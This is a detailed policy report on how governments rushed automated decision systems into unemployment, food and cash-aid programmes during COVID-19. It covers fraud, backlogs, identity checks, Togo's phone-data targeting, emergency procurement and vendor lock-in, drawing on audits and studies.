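# How crises accelerate automated decision systems faster than their safeguards

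## Why governments automated benefit programmes in 2020

An automated decision system is software that makes or largely settles a decision about a person, such as whether to pay, hold or deny a benefit claim. Governments had used these systems in welfare programmes for years before the COVID-19 pandemic. They hurriedly added more in 2020 and 2021, because millions of people lost their work within weeks and benefit offices could not keep up. Safeguards, which prevent, detect or repair wrong decisions, often came later. They include tests before launch, notices to claimants, review by an official, appeals, audits and contract terms.

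The best documented case is unemployment insurance (UI) in the United States, which pays people who lost work through no fault of their own. Roughly one American adult in eight received it in 2020, according to *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025), a law review article on automation in state benefit agencies. The count is uncertain, as census records suggest 23.6 million people received UI and tax records suggest 45.4 million.

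### How a claim works

Each state runs its own unemployment insurance (UI) programme under federal rules, and the US Department of Labor supervises. State taxes on employers pay for most regular benefits. A federal tax on employers pays for administration, which the department funds through grants to the states. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes this arrangement in *Unemployment Insurance* (2022).

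A worker files an unemployment claim with the state and explains how the job ended. The state checks whether the worker earned enough recently, lost the job through no fault of their own, and is able, available and looking for work. It also notifies the employer, who can dispute the claim, for instance by saying that the worker quit. If the two accounts differ, an adjudicator questions one or both sides, which can take weeks. Either side can appeal the decision to an administrative law judge. A successful claimant must regularly certify that they still qualify, every two weeks in Illinois. In ordinary times, the first payment arrives two to three weeks after the claim.

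Software already did much of this work before 2020. The Illinois Office of the Auditor General's *Performance Audit of the IDES Unemployment Insurance Programs* (2023) describes one state's system in unusual detail. The Illinois Department of Employment Security (IDES), which runs the state's unemployment insurance, had a system that compared each application with Social Security data, wage records and the files of the Illinois Secretary of State, flagged any mismatches, and calculated the weekly benefit. Staff had to clear each flag by hand.

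States have two competing federal duties in this process. They must pay benefits "when due", and they must give a claimant notice and a chance to respond before denying a benefit, a requirement tied to the constitutional guarantee of due process. GAO reports that the Labor Department regards many improper payments as unpreventable because these duties often require a state to pay before it has all the facts, and the state learns afterwards that it should not have paid.

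The department expects states to make 87 per cent of first payments within two or three weeks, depending on the state. Each quarter, reviewers score a sample of 60 to 100 eligibility decisions per state for fact-finding and legal reasoning. In a separate programme, Benefit Accuracy Measurement, state investigators reconstruct several hundred randomly chosen cases a year, both paid and denied, to find out how often the agency was wrong and why. Enforcement is weak. A state that falls short writes a corrective action plan, and states submitted 874 of these in 2022. The only harsher sanction is to withdraw all of a state's administrative funding, which the department appears never to have done, according to Ho and colleagues.

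### The surge

Illinois received 39,916 new regular claims in February 2020, 432,420 in March and 517,948 in April. Visits to the department's website rose from about 160,000 in 2019 to over 126 million in 2020, and the claims system crashed. Other states had similar or larger increases. Ho and colleagues, drawing on GAO's figures, put regular claims early in the pandemic at 11 to 33 times their earlier level, not counting applicants to the new federal programmes.

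State unemployment agencies entered March 2020 with administrative budgets sized for low unemployment. Their federal administrative grants depend partly on how many claims they handle, and unemployment just before the pandemic was the lowest since 1969. Between 2010 and 2019 the grants fell from about $3.2 billion to $2.5 billion a year, a drop of 21 per cent, or 32 per cent after inflation. The grants increase when claims rise, but agencies cannot train adjudicators as quickly as the money arrives.

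Claimants waited longer for benefits during the pandemic. Before it, about 90 per cent of first payments went out within three weeks. That share fell to nearly 50 per cent and did not rise above 80 per cent again until 2023. Around 250,000 people, a tenth of the first applicants, waited more than seventy days. The national pass rate in federal reviews of decision quality also fell, from over 80 per cent to below 60 per cent, although Illinois stayed above the 75 per cent standard in every quarter for which it reported a score.

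Illinois handled the volume of claims partly by suspending some of its identity cross-matches, or running them offline, from March 2020. Applicants had previously had to pass these checks before they could register, and the checks took so long to run that they overloaded the system. The change let more claims through, including more false ones. The Illinois Office of the Auditor General describes timely payment and fraud prevention as "competing concepts". That is fair for a week in April 2020, but less obviously true over a year, when an agency has time to build faster checks.

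### Why the new programme was easy to defraud

Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) in the CARES Act of 27 March 2020 for self-employed, gig and other workers not covered by regular unemployment insurance. It was the first nationwide unemployment programme to include such workers. The federal government paid the whole cost, while the states decided who qualified. The programme ended in September 2021.

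The usual checks were of little use for freelancers, who have no employer the state can ask and usually no quarterly wage report on file. Under the Act, applicants themselves certified that they had lost work or income for one of a list of COVID-related reasons. In Illinois, an approved applicant received at least $198 a week without proving any earnings, and only those who wanted more had to send tax documents. The first version of the state's PUA system checked less than the Act required. Applicants were supposed to have been refused regular UI first, but until 18 July 2020 the system did not check whether they had even applied for it. Until February 2021, the form did not ask applicants to certify that they were self-employed or in a similar position. Auditors also found no adequate control to stop claims in the names of children under 14.

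This design made it easier to claim benefits with a stolen identity because there was no employer to object. The person most likely to notice a false claim was the real owner of the name, and many of the fraud cases in Illinois did reach the department through victims of identity theft. *Me, Myself, and My Digital Double* (Gilman, 2022) describes criminal syndicates filing claims in the names of millions of Americans.

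Backdating made each false claim worth more. For most of 2020, a new PUA applicant could claim for weeks of unemployment going back to 27 January, and until late July Congress added $600 a week to every unemployment payment. Someone in Illinois who applied at the end of July and claimed for the 17 weeks of the supplement could collect at least $798 for each week, or about $13,600 at once. Auditors found that 158,054 PUA claimants had received a single payment of $10,000 or more within 30 days of applying, for a total of over $2.3 billion, but noted that these payments were not necessarily fraudulent. A real hairdresser whose shop had closed in March was owed the same lump sum, so payment size could not distinguish real claims from false ones.

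The losses fell heavily on the new programme. Illinois reported $3.20 billion in PUA overpayments and $2.04 billion in the regular system, although the regular system had paid out more than two and a half times as much as PUA. Those totals include honest mistakes. The state classed $2.80 billion of the total as identity theft, which it cannot recover because the person named on the claim never received the money. Congress first required proof of employment in a law of 27 December 2020, nine months after it created the programme.

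GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) gives the main official estimate of fraud nationwide, between $100 billion and $135 billion from April 2020 to May 2023. The estimate covers regular UI and all the temporary programmes, not just PUA. It equals 11 to 15 per cent of all benefits paid, which MeriTalk (2023), a news outlet on government technology, puts at about $900 billion. GAO matched a sample of payments against other federal databases and used statistical models to extend the result to all payments. An earlier GAO report, also titled *Unemployment Insurance*, used a cruder method, applying the low end of the Labor Department's fraud rate for regular UI to the pandemic programmes. It estimated over $60 billion in fraud, a figure GAO warned readers to treat with caution.

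The Labor Department objected to the higher estimate. It criticised the sampling and told GAO that the model "likely overestimates the level of fraud", but it did not dispute that fraud was rampant at the start, according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023). GAO stood by its range. Even on a much lower figure, the losses were enormous, and there was political pressure to stop them. But agencies could not tell from an estimate of the total which claims to stop. By May 2023 states had identified $5.3 billion in fraudulent overpayments, about a twentieth of GAO's lower bound, and had recovered $1.2 billion.

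### The three tools

States reached for software to deal with both problems, the false claims and the queue.

Identity proofing checks that applicants are who they say they are. The system compares an applicant's details with an existing database, and many versions also match a photograph of a document to the applicant's face. The United States has no national identity card, so states relied on driving licences, credit files and private vendors.

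A fraud score is a number that a model or a set of rules gives a claim to indicate how likely it is to be fraudulent. The agency investigates claims that score above a threshold it chooses, or stops paying them. A legitimate claim that scores above the threshold is a false positive.

In 2020, states launched chatbots to relieve telephone lines on which claimants in Florida and Wyoming reported waits of eight hours or more. The chatbots answered claimants' questions in a text window. Most were simple menus of topics with prepared replies, linked by if-then rules.

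Fraud detection was the oldest of the three in UI, since Michigan had introduced an automated system for it in 2013, but in the pandemic cases with clear dates it came last. When Illinois opened its PUA programme in May 2020, it checked applicants' identities through the credit bureau Experian and sent anyone who opted out to a human reviewer. By late June nearly three-quarters of states had a chatbot for questions about COVID-19 and unemployment. California's best-known fraud-scoring system dates from December 2020, and the state later stopped payment on 1.1 million claims that the system had flagged. Other states may have followed a different order. Gilman describes the new identity requirements and automated fraud detection as a frantic response to theft already under way, so agencies were often adding these checks to programmes that had been paying people for months.

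### Haste or neglect

One explanation for what followed is that a crisis shortens the time needed to deploy a system but not to build its safeguards. An agency can suspend its purchasing rules and rent a finished product, but it cannot as easily speed up a test that compares months of outcomes or an appeal that needs a trained person to hear it.

Illinois signed a contract for its Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) software on 28 April 2020, took applications from 11 May and made its first payments on 15 May. For regular unemployment insurance, staff had tested the weekly benefit calculations every year since 2010. They first ran that test on PUA in November 2021, two months after the programme had ended. An annual test would probably have revealed that the system was using an out-of-date payment chart, which left some claimants with $484 a week instead of $505.

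There were also gaps in the accuracy audits. Benefit Accuracy Measurement never covered Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, and an Illinois official told the auditors that there was no other process for measuring the accuracy of its payments and denials. For regular unemployment insurance, the state suspended the audits early in the pandemic, resumed them for paid claims in July 2020, and resumed them for denied claims only in February 2021. For most of a year, the programme was therefore not sampling Illinois denials to see how many were wrong, when the state was under the most pressure to reject false claims.

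The rival explanation is that the safeguards were already missing and the crisis exposed the gap. This explanation has a good deal of support. Another GAO report of June 2022, also titled *Unemployment Insurance*, describes trouble running UI in ordinary times as well as downturns, and the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* lists systemic weaknesses against fraud and error that predate the pandemic. From 2010 to 2019, during a long recovery, states met the federal standard for decision quality only 52 per cent of the time, and New Jersey, Florida and Pennsylvania met it less than 5 per cent of the time. Illinois had no plan for a recession of any size. Michigan's problems in 2013 are the hardest to blame on haste, because there was no pandemic. Its system accused about 40,000 people of fraud over two years, mostly without human review, and a later analysis found that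 93 per cent of its fraud findings were wrong.

Haste and neglect can both be true of one agency. In Georgia, the audit *GDOL's unemployment insurance pandemic response* treats delays as inevitable given the number of claims, but also blames them partly on the labour department's own claims and customer service systems. The two causes need different remedies. Agencies that acted in haste need safeguards they can introduce as fast as the software. A faster emergency procedure will not help much where the cause was neglect, because an agency that never tested its systems in normal times has no testing process to speed up.

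The history of each safeguard helps separate the effects of the crisis from weaknesses that existed before it. Illinois had working identity cross-matches in February 2020 and turned some off in March because of the crisis, but it had no recession plan in either month. The years after 2021 provide a further test. Claims had fallen and the deadlines had passed, so an agency that had only been short of time could add the safeguards it had skipped.

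## Choosing what to automate when claims surge

In the first weeks, an agency with more claims than it can process has five broad choices: find more staff, drop steps, pay people based on existing records, add checks, or let software decide some claims. Most states did several of these at once.

In the week ending 22 August 2020, California's Employment Development Department (EDD), which runs the state's unemployment insurance, received an average of 60,368 online claims a day. Its system sent 24,147 of them to staff, who had never completed more than 2,400 a day in 2019 or 2020. Because claims reached staff faster than they could clear them, the backlog was growing by at least ten thousand claims a day. Richardson and Pahlka, who led a team that the governor sent into the department for six weeks that summer, report these figures in *Employment Development Department Strike Team Detailed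 Assessment and Recommendations* (2020).

### More staff

Hiring more staff keeps decisions with people. Congress made it easier by waiving federal merit-hiring rules so that states could bring in contractors, but it was still slow. Florida increased its staff by 93 per cent, and officials told GAO that this was not enough. Minnesota officials used the Labor Department's staffing model and found that they would need about 4,000 people. The agency had 1,500, according to Ho and colleagues, and officials called the higher number impractical. The agency also needed people who already understood complicated claims, and few of them were looking for work.

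Arizona cut training for adjudicators from the usual six to eight weeks to five and set up an internal help line for new staff. In California the training manual ran to 800 pages, and a recruit needed six months to learn to process claims. The department raised the number of people on recomputations, a specialised accounting job, from 42 in January to 557 in August. The strike team found that the new recruits were not qualified to do any of the work in that queue. Meanwhile, experienced staff had set aside their own claims to train the recruits, and recomputations took two to five times as long in July as in January.

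The telephone lines had the same trouble. By early August EDD had 1,561 agents on its technical help line, and in one week they answered 167,443 calls. At most 1.4 per cent of those calls resolved the caller's problem, and nearly all of the resolved calls were password resets. The department was reporting the number of calls it answered, which kept rising.

New staff did help with work that required no knowledge of unemployment law. Minnesota had them answer callers' simple questions, and Michigan borrowed staff from other agencies to unlock accounts. Richardson and Pahlka wanted California's recruits to open and sort mail, because claimants' identity documents were sitting in unopened envelopes. The state had hired hundreds of call agents but not the 40 people it needed to open and scan mail.

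In its reply to the governor, EDD (2020) acknowledged that it had entered the year staffed for 3.9 per cent unemployment, and promised to reduce manual work. *Overseeing Improvements at EDD During COVID 19* (2020), a briefing from the state's Legislative Analyst's Office (LAO), describes how EDD then planned a two-week reset to install new identity software and return experienced staff to pending claims.

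### The case for automating fast

The strongest argument for automation is that waiting also harms people. For much of 2020, more than a third of unemployment insurance applicants waited over a month for their money. One man in GAO's discussion groups had his car repossessed and temporarily lost his electricity. Others drew on retirement savings, borrowed from relatives or went to food pantries. Even if the state eventually pays everything it owes, the money comes too late to prevent these losses. An agency that refuses to use imperfect software therefore still has to account for the harm caused by delay.

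Software also has to be judged against the officials it would replace, who make many mistakes. In the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households buy food, reviewers found that 34 per cent of denials in 2019 and 45 per cent in 2023 were wrong or broke procedure. A surge makes human decisions worse because tired staff and half-trained recruits handle more of them, while software that works can process the ten-thousandth claim as fast as the first.

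Wisconsin offers the best example of fast automation. The state had hired more than 1,300 people but still had a backlog of 770,000 claims. Working with Google, it trained a model on claims that officials had already decided. Claims went on hold when the system could not immediately confirm eligibility, and the model estimated how likely it was that each held claim should be approved. The software could then lift the hold or leave the claim for staff, but it could not deny anyone. Ho and colleagues report that the backlog disappeared within a month and that response times fell to two or three business days.

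The Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau projected weekly error rates of 5.5 to 26.8 per cent over the AI's six months of use, although the head of the state's unemployment division said it "made no mistakes". The department had tested the model before launch by comparing its predictions with how staff had resolved past holds, but had no proper procedure for checking its accuracy afterwards. It rejected the bureau's call for continued testing, apparently because it took this to mean retraining the model. The bureau also told the department to get written assurance from the US Labor Department that the model met federal rules on reviewing the facts of a claim. In announcing the audit, the bureau called the department's use of the model a significant deficiency in internal control.

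It is hard to say whether the model did better or worse than people. Federal reviewers fail 29 to 33 per cent of ordinary decisions, but a decision can fail for a poor explanation as well as for a wrong outcome. Wisconsin's model could only release a claim or pass it on. A critic who spoke to TMJ4, a Milwaukee television station, compared it with Michigan's fraud system, which differed in an important way because it accused people of fraud. A wrongly released claim could still hurt the claimant, because the state may ask for the money back.

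Automation does not always save time either. In 2021 Connecticut introduced a bot to prepare SNAP renewals for staff, and the average time to a decision went up. Officials thought workers were repeating the bot's work because poor training had left them distrustful of it. Some workers believed its notes asking for a manual review came from a colleague avoiding the job. Time to a decision also depends on how quickly claimants reply, so the bot may not explain the whole increase.

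### Removing work before automating it

Much of California's manual work was unnecessary. Identity checks accounted for 78 per cent of the claims the system sent to staff. One flag caught applicants who gave a middle initial when their Social Security record had none. The strike team asked EDD to switch off such flags until a better identity check was ready. EDD delayed, arguing that so many applications probably meant more fraud. According to the team, hundreds of thousands of the claims that went to manual processing in late August could have avoided it.

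The flags caught few impostors. Of 183,167 identity cases from May to July, staff judged 804 to involve impostors, or 0.44 per cent (the report prints .04 per cent by mistake). Fraud may still have been common, because tens of thousands of people never answered the department's request for documents, and staff assumed that they were fraudsters. Richardson and Pahlka suggested other reasons for the missing replies, such as the unopened post and 7,695 addresses that were too long for the database, so that letters to them would be returned. Nobody had the data to tell which explanation was right. The department had some reason to fear fraud, as PUA claims jumped to almost 120,000 a day at the end of August. But a thief with a stolen Social Security number could often pass the automated check and so avoid the manual one.

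An extra check is quick to add, but the burden falls mostly on eligible people who struggle with paperwork. In California, 56,256 people sent identity documents that were not on the approved list, and the Employment Development Department disqualified 11,404 of them for it. Department employees who tested the new upload tool made the same mistake.

Federal regulations require an interview before a household can receive food assistance through SNAP, although the statute does not (Fortune, 2024). A 2021 review of California data found that 31 per cent of applicants in Los Angeles County were refused for missing the interview and 6 per cent for not meeting the eligibility rules. Moynihan notes in *Making SNAP Interviews More Flexible Increases Take-up* that some people receive the appointment letter after the appointment has passed. States face no penalty for high rates of procedural denial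 (denial over a missed step), and many do not track these rates closely.

On 26 March 2020, the day before Congress created PUA, the US Department of Agriculture, which oversees SNAP, gave states blanket approval to adjust the programme's interviews. *SNAP – Adjusting Interview Requirements Due to Novel Coronavirus* (2020) shows that the department approved some states' requests and refused others in later months. But Heflin, Fannin and Lopoo found in *Local Control, Discretion, and Administrative Burden* (2023) that, in ten states where counties run the programme, only 27 per cent of counties waived the interview.

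*Waiving SNAP Interviews during the COVID19 Pandemic Increased SNAP Caseloads* (Heflin, Fannin and colleagues, 2024) reports that counties that waived the interview had caseloads about 5 per cent higher in early 2021. We can't tell from caseloads how many of the extra households were eligible. The best check would be the programme's payment error rate, which rose after the pandemic. *SNAP Includes Extensive Payment Accuracy System*, by the Washington think tank CBPP, attributes the rise largely to pandemic difficulties in the states and partly to a 2022 change in how reviewers count errors. Neither explanation isolates the effect of waiving the interview. FRAC (2022), an anti-hunger group that supports the waivers, reports that state administrators called them "critical for managing caseloads".

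During the pandemic, states stopped checking whether people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, still qualified. Enrolment rose by 32.4 per cent to 94.5 million. The checks resumed in April 2023, and by mid-2024 more than 23 million people had lost coverage, about 70 per cent of them for procedural reasons. ideas42 (2024), a behavioural design group, thinks many were probably still eligible. The pause kept them covered while it lasted but did not fix the renewal process.

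Unemployment agencies had less freedom to cut steps from claims processing. States could waive the work-search rule and the unpaid first week of a claim. Waiving the work search was sensible during a lockdown, and it also suspended a requirement that had been a common source of improper payments. But waiving the unpaid week removed time that some states had to detect fraud before the first payment.

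Kentucky went further with "Auto-Pay", which paid existing claimants without asking for the weekly wage reports that show whether they still qualify. The Kentucky Auditor of Public Accounts (2022) summed it up as "Good intentions, bad results." The state paid out $665 million while Auto-Pay ran. The auditor did not claim that all of these payments were wrong, and could not work out how much the state had overpaid or still owed, according to The Advocate-Messenger's *Audit shows state workers took nearly $117K in jobless benefits*. That calculation required the wage reports the state had not collected.

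California made a similar attempt when it paused regular certification for PUA, but the US Labor Department ruled that claimants still had to certify. The state then hired a contractor to build a tool that collected the missing answers. For other claims, it approved the forms regardless of what claimants had written and expected to review millions of them by hand later. This postponed the work, whereas the SNAP waiver removed it because the federal agency had agreed in advance that states could skip the interview.

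### Togo's Novissi programme

Togo had no income records and no time to collect them. On 8 April 2020 it launched Novissi, a cash programme for informal workers around the capital, Lomé, where lockdown had stopped many from earning. The government used its voter roll, updated in late 2019, which listed each person's home and occupation. People applied by dialling a code on a basic phone. This first phase, which used no machine learning, paid about 510,000 people roughly $20 a month through mobile money.

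The second phase was meant for the rural poor, who could not be identified from the voter roll. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe how they helped the government and the charity GiveDirectly choose recipients.

The researchers began with existing estimates of wealth for every 2.4-kilometre square of the country, which a model had derived from satellite images. They averaged these by canton, the smallest administrative area, giving more weight to more populous squares. The government chose the 100 poorest of 397 cantons. The researchers surveyed thousands of mobile subscribers by phone in September 2020 and used 8,915 of the responses. They estimated how poor each person was with a proxy means test, which predicts a household's spending from facts such as what it owns. They then trained a model to predict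 the test's result from each person's phone-use records. The model scored other subscribers, and the programme paid those it ranked poorest. It had money for 29 per cent of people in the eligible areas.

The researchers measured exclusion error, the share of the poorest 29 per cent whom a method would miss. They tested the rural programme and simulated a national one. The figures below follow from their published results.

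| Method | Rural programme | National simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Best rule using occupation | 59% | 48% |
| Full registry, asset index | 70% | 46% |
| Full registry, poverty scorecard | no data | 40% |
| Full registry, proxy means test | no data | 37% |
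| Random choice | 70% | 71% |

Across the two tests, the phone method made 4 to 21 per cent fewer exclusion errors than geographic targeting. In the national simulation, it made 9 to 35 per cent more of these errors than methods that need a full social registry, which Togo did not have. These are relative differences, so the 21 per cent is the fall from 67 to 53. The asset index did badly in the rural test, where the survey recorded only ten assets.

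The model was therefore better than the alternatives Togo could use in the countryside, but it still missed more than half of the people it was meant to reach. In the national simulation, a rule that paid farm workers did slightly better than the model. Precision also fell by 10 to 14 per cent when the data or the model was about 18 months old, which would have erased nearly all of the model's advantage over geographic targeting.

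Many people dropped out before the model could rank them. Only 35 to 46 per cent of those eligible to register tried, and 72 per cent of those who tried succeeded, after an average of four attempts. In a survey from 2018 and 2019, 33 per cent of rural women owned a phone, compared with 71 per cent of rural men. The researchers found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but they tested only households with phone records.

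Ho and colleagues describe American states' experiments with AI as largely unexamined, and those experiments lacked several features of Novissi's evaluation. Novissi's evaluation used a survey to identify who was poor, independently of the programme's decisions. Wisconsin compared its model with past decisions by staff, so a model that copied an official's mistake would have counted as correct. Aiken and colleagues also compared the Novissi model with methods the government could realistically have used, counted the eligible people each one missed, and checked the results by sex, ethnicity, religion, age and household type. They used the September survey both to train and to test the model, and registrations followed in November, so measurement did not require a long delay.

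The evaluation had weaknesses too. The researchers were judging a method they had designed, only 35 per cent of the people they called completed the survey, and the proxy means test captures about half of the variation in household spending. Novissi also had a fixed budget that could not cover everyone who was poor. Unemployment insurance is owed to everyone who qualifies, so a 53 per cent exclusion error would be indefensible there.

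### Sorting tasks by how reversible an error is

An official choosing what to automate can start by dropping the steps that the law allows the agency to skip. For each remaining task, the official can ask what would happen to the claimant if the software were wrong and nobody noticed for a month. Correcting the record is usually easy, but it may be hard to put the claimant back where they were. The harder that is, the less the software should decide alone.

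| Task | Cost of an error | Who should settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting scanned post, copying data between systems | Some delay, or a wrong entry that staff can fix before money moves | Software, with staff checking a sample |
| Releasing an ordinary weekly payment | A small overpayment, which the claimant may have to repay | Software, with a limit on the amount and regular checks |
| Releasing months of back pay at once | A large loss, rarely recoverable if the identity was stolen | Software only after a further check, otherwise an official |
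| Denying or stopping a benefit | Lost income, and debts that later payment does not undo | An official, by a deadline |
| Finding that someone committed fraud | A penalty, a debt and a damaging record | An official, after hearing from the claimant |

Wisconsin's tool mostly fits this rule because it could release claims but not refuse them, although it lacked the regular checks. Another good candidate for automation was a task in California's Work Share programme, which pays people whose employers have cut their hours. Every winter, staff compared each employer's holiday schedule with each worker's plan by hand, which created a six-week backlog. Software can do that comparison, and staff can correct a mistake in the next payment.

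The rule accepts more wrong payments in return for fewer wrongful denials. That trade is reasonable where wage records support the claim and payments are small, but bad for a programme like PUA in 2020, which had few records to check and paid thousands of dollars at a time. The limit on each automatic payment therefore matters a great deal.

Leaving a claim for an official also doesn't protect the claimant if no official is free, because an endless hold has the same effect as a denial. So the agency has to check that its staff can handle the remaining manual work. In California, an automated identity check would have removed about 78 per cent of the manual claims but still left about 5,400 a day, more than twice as many as staff had ever completed in a day.

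## Buying a system under emergency rules and keeping a way out

Once an agency has chosen what to automate, it usually has to buy the software. In an ordinary purchase, it publishes a description of what it needs, invites suppliers to bid, scores the bids against criteria announced in advance, and publishes the result, which losing bidders can challenge. This can take months, but officials have to write down what a good system would do, and they learn what rival suppliers would charge.

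Governors could suspend these rules by declaring a disaster. In Illinois, a proclamation of 9 March 2020 suspended the state's procurement code for purchases needed to respond to COVID-19, except where federal law required its provisions. Each agency decided whether a purchase qualified. On the state cover forms for both contracts described below, the date of the public notice inviting bids is entered as "N/A".

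The exemption from competitive bidding made sense in April 2020. Illinois opened Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) 45 days after Congress created it, and full bidding would probably have left freelancers waiting for benefits into the summer. The case for the exemption was weaker in September, when the state used the same power to buy fraud-scoring software.

### Two Illinois contracts

The Illinois Department of Employment Security's *The Unemployment Framework for Automated Claim & Tax Services (uFACTS) system* is a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte for the software that took and processed PUA claims. The department's *Fraud Detection and Case Management Solutions* is a contract with Pondera Solutions, a fraud-detection company that Thomson Reuters had bought in March 2020. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research group in Washington, obtained both contracts through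 freedom of information requests and published them.

| Term | Deloitte, PUA claims system | Pondera, fraud scores and case files |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor signed | 24 April 2020 | 10 September 2020 |
| Planned launch | 11 May 2020 | 22 February 2021 |
| Maximum price | $9,490,000 | $854,329 |
| End date | 31 December 2020 | 15 September 2021 |
| Renewal | Up to nine more years, at a price to be agreed | Up to ten years in total, with the fee rising 3% a year |
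| Time to check each key deliverable | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| Leaving without cause | 30 days' notice, no penalty | 30 days' notice, no penalty |
| Right to use the software | Permanent, but only for PUA and disaster claims | While the subscription lasts |
| Cap on the vendor's liability | Total fees, with exceptions | None in the liability clause |

Deloitte's payment schedule called for $5.5 million of its fee at or before launch. The rest paid for a temporary help desk and seven months of support at $535,000 a month. The first invoice, for $700,000, had an estimated date of 20 April, four days before Deloitte signed the contract, which suggests that the firm began work before signing.

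Illinois also agreed to pay Pondera early, with 60 per cent of the first year's subscription due when the project started. A week later the state would pay $198,000 for a single check of about 1.1 million existing claimants against Thomson Reuters' identity records. By 22 September, five months before the fraud-scoring software was due to run, it would have owed 69 per cent of the total price. The subscription year had already started, so the state was paying for twelve months of the software but could expect less than seven months of use.

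The single check was a good candidate for an emergency purchase, because it covered every claim since 1 March and the company was to deliver it within two weeks. The subscription cost more than three times as much and would not produce live scores until the following February. Illinois could have bought the check immediately and invited bids for the subscription. That would have delayed live scoring further while false claims kept arriving, but it would have given the state a second price and product to compare.

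Neither contract's main terms set a standard for wrong decisions, such as how many legitimate claimants the software could flag or underpay. The state could reject a deliverable only for "defects", which meant material departures from the agreed specifications. If officials did not reply within 48 hours, the deliverable counted as accepted. Pondera promised to respond within four hours if its system failed for everyone, and within two business days if the fault was minor. It also promised an early report on the number and types of flags its rules had raised. The sales material attached to the contract measured success in money, claiming that one state had got back 8.5 times what it spent in 2018.

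For at least three years, both vendors had to keep "books and records" on the contract's performance and the amounts charged, and open them to the state's Auditor General. An auditor could argue that fraud scores are such records, but the clause gives no express right to test the software. For security, Pondera had to supply annual reports on its controls and pay outsiders to try to break into its system. The main terms require no equivalent check on whether the system flagged the right people.

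Deloitte's warranty on its software lasted 45 days, to late June 2020 if the launch went to plan. Staff first tested PUA's benefit calculations in November 2021, long after the warranty had expired. The monthly support payments might have covered later repairs, but only if someone had found the fault. The contract capped Deloitte's general liability at the fees it earned. Illinois later reported PUA overpayments more than 300 times as large as the contract's maximum price. The programme's design explains much of that loss, but a supplier with such a cap has little financial reason to worry about wrong payments.

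Haste explains why there was no competition better than it explains why the contracts lack accuracy terms. Both contracts use the state's standard form and keep most of its clauses on audits, termination and public records. The form is meant for all kinds of purchases, and it has a paragraph on heating and plumbing contracts but none on decisions made by software. An ordinary competition based on the same form could also have left out accuracy terms, unless officials had added them to the specifications. The extra time in September may have improved other terms, since Pondera accepted wider liability and a fixed formula for renewal prices, but Deloitte may also have had more bargaining power.

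### How lock-in forms

Vendor lock-in occurs when leaving a supplier would be so expensive or disruptive, or would lose so much data, that an agency stays even when dissatisfied. Illinois could formally leave either vendor within 30 days, but the practical obstacles to leaving grow after an agency signs the contract.

Changing vendors starts to get harder when the first vendor connects its product to the agency's old systems. Before Pondera could score a claim, Illinois had to supply three years of claims, weekly certifications and employer tax records, along with guides to each database. Its staff also had to help set the thresholds. Pondera expected this to take three to four months from the day it received the data, and a rival would need much of the same work from the same people. Installation can also interrupt the service, which officials would have to consider before changing systems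 again. California took no new unemployment claims during a two-week reset in autumn 2020 to install an identity check, according to Route Fifty's *California installs for unemployment identity verification* (2020).

California's supplier was ID.me, a private company that checks identity documents, often with a face match. Claimants open accounts with the company, not with the state. According to *Fraud Tools Assessment*, a February 2025 report to the state legislature by California's Employment Development Department (EDD), about a million Californians passed the check for unemployment insurance in the first nine months of 2024. Of these, 64 per cent counted as "pre-verified", presumably because they already had an ID.me account. This saves people time, but a change of supplier would make hundreds of thousands of them prove who they are again. EDD received no information about claimants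 who gave up on ID.me's website, so it could not easily see what had gone wrong.

The agency may also lose the ability to do the work itself. Before New York hired ID.me, staff checked each claimant's documents by hand, which often took weeks, according to *Governor Cuomo Announces Launch of New ID Verification Tool* (2021). If those employees move to other jobs, the state has to rebuild a team before it can stop using ID.me. Poor documentation of a vendor's system makes leaving harder. EDD began using Pondera's software, through Thomson Reuters, in December 2020. More than four years later, it was still identifying the limits of what the company had told it about the software's algorithms and rules.

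When the contract nears its end, officials must choose between keeping a system that at least runs and taking on the cost and risk of installing another. If they renew without inviting bids, they never learn what other vendors would have offered. The next renewal is harder to refuse, because by then more claimants have accounts and fewer staff remember the old procedure.

Fear of blame probably adds to the pressure. If an official switches off a fraud tool and losses rise, legislators can measure the damage and name the person responsible. Honest claimants whom the tool stopped are much harder to count. Officials seldom write this motive down, so the evidence for it is indirect, but California's figures show the imbalance. During those nine months of 2024, EDD credited ID.me with preventing 7,028 fraudulent unemployment claims, an estimate by ID.me's own analysts. Another 139,931 people,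 about twenty times as many, gave up or failed the check without being counted as fraudulent. EDD did not report how many of them were entitled to benefits.

### New York stayed and California partly left

New York's purchase of ID.me has most of the signs of lock-in. *New York's Chosen AI Keeps Users From Collecting Unemployment* (Heilweil, 2023) reports that the state spent $4.7 million on the system during the pandemic. The labour department, which called the deal an emergency procurement, told the state comptroller's office that it had considered several vendors and picked ID.me because other states already used it. The comptroller's office later extended the deal as a "single source" contract, without competing bids.

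In November 2022 the comptroller reported that the department had failed to track critical measures of the software's performance. ID.me had said that 10 to 15 per cent of people have trouble with its automated check and need help from its staff. In New York the share was 25 per cent, or just over 180,000 people.

New York kept ID.me but eventually reduced the number of people who had to use it. The state sent only suspicious claims to the company from February to June 2021, then sent all claims until July 2022, and then went back to sending only suspicious ones.

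The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) asked for records about the system in 2021. The department released them only after the NYCLU and the American Civil Liberties Union sued in June 2023. The state was still relying on ID.me in March 2024, according to NYCLU (2024). A notice from the NYS Department of Labor also directs claimants to the company, but it is undated, so it does not show whether New York still uses the service in late 2026.

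California shows that an agency can change vendors, though slowly. Its Employment Development Department (EDD) introduced ID.me in October 2020 and held a competition among four identity-checking companies in 2023. The winner, Socure, compares what claimants enter with other data and can check most people within the state's own website. EDD acted after applicants objected to the existing requirements, according to Route Fifty's *California rolls out AI-powered ID verification for benefits* (2025). It planned to send 10 per cent of unemployment claimants to Socure at first, and eventually all of them.

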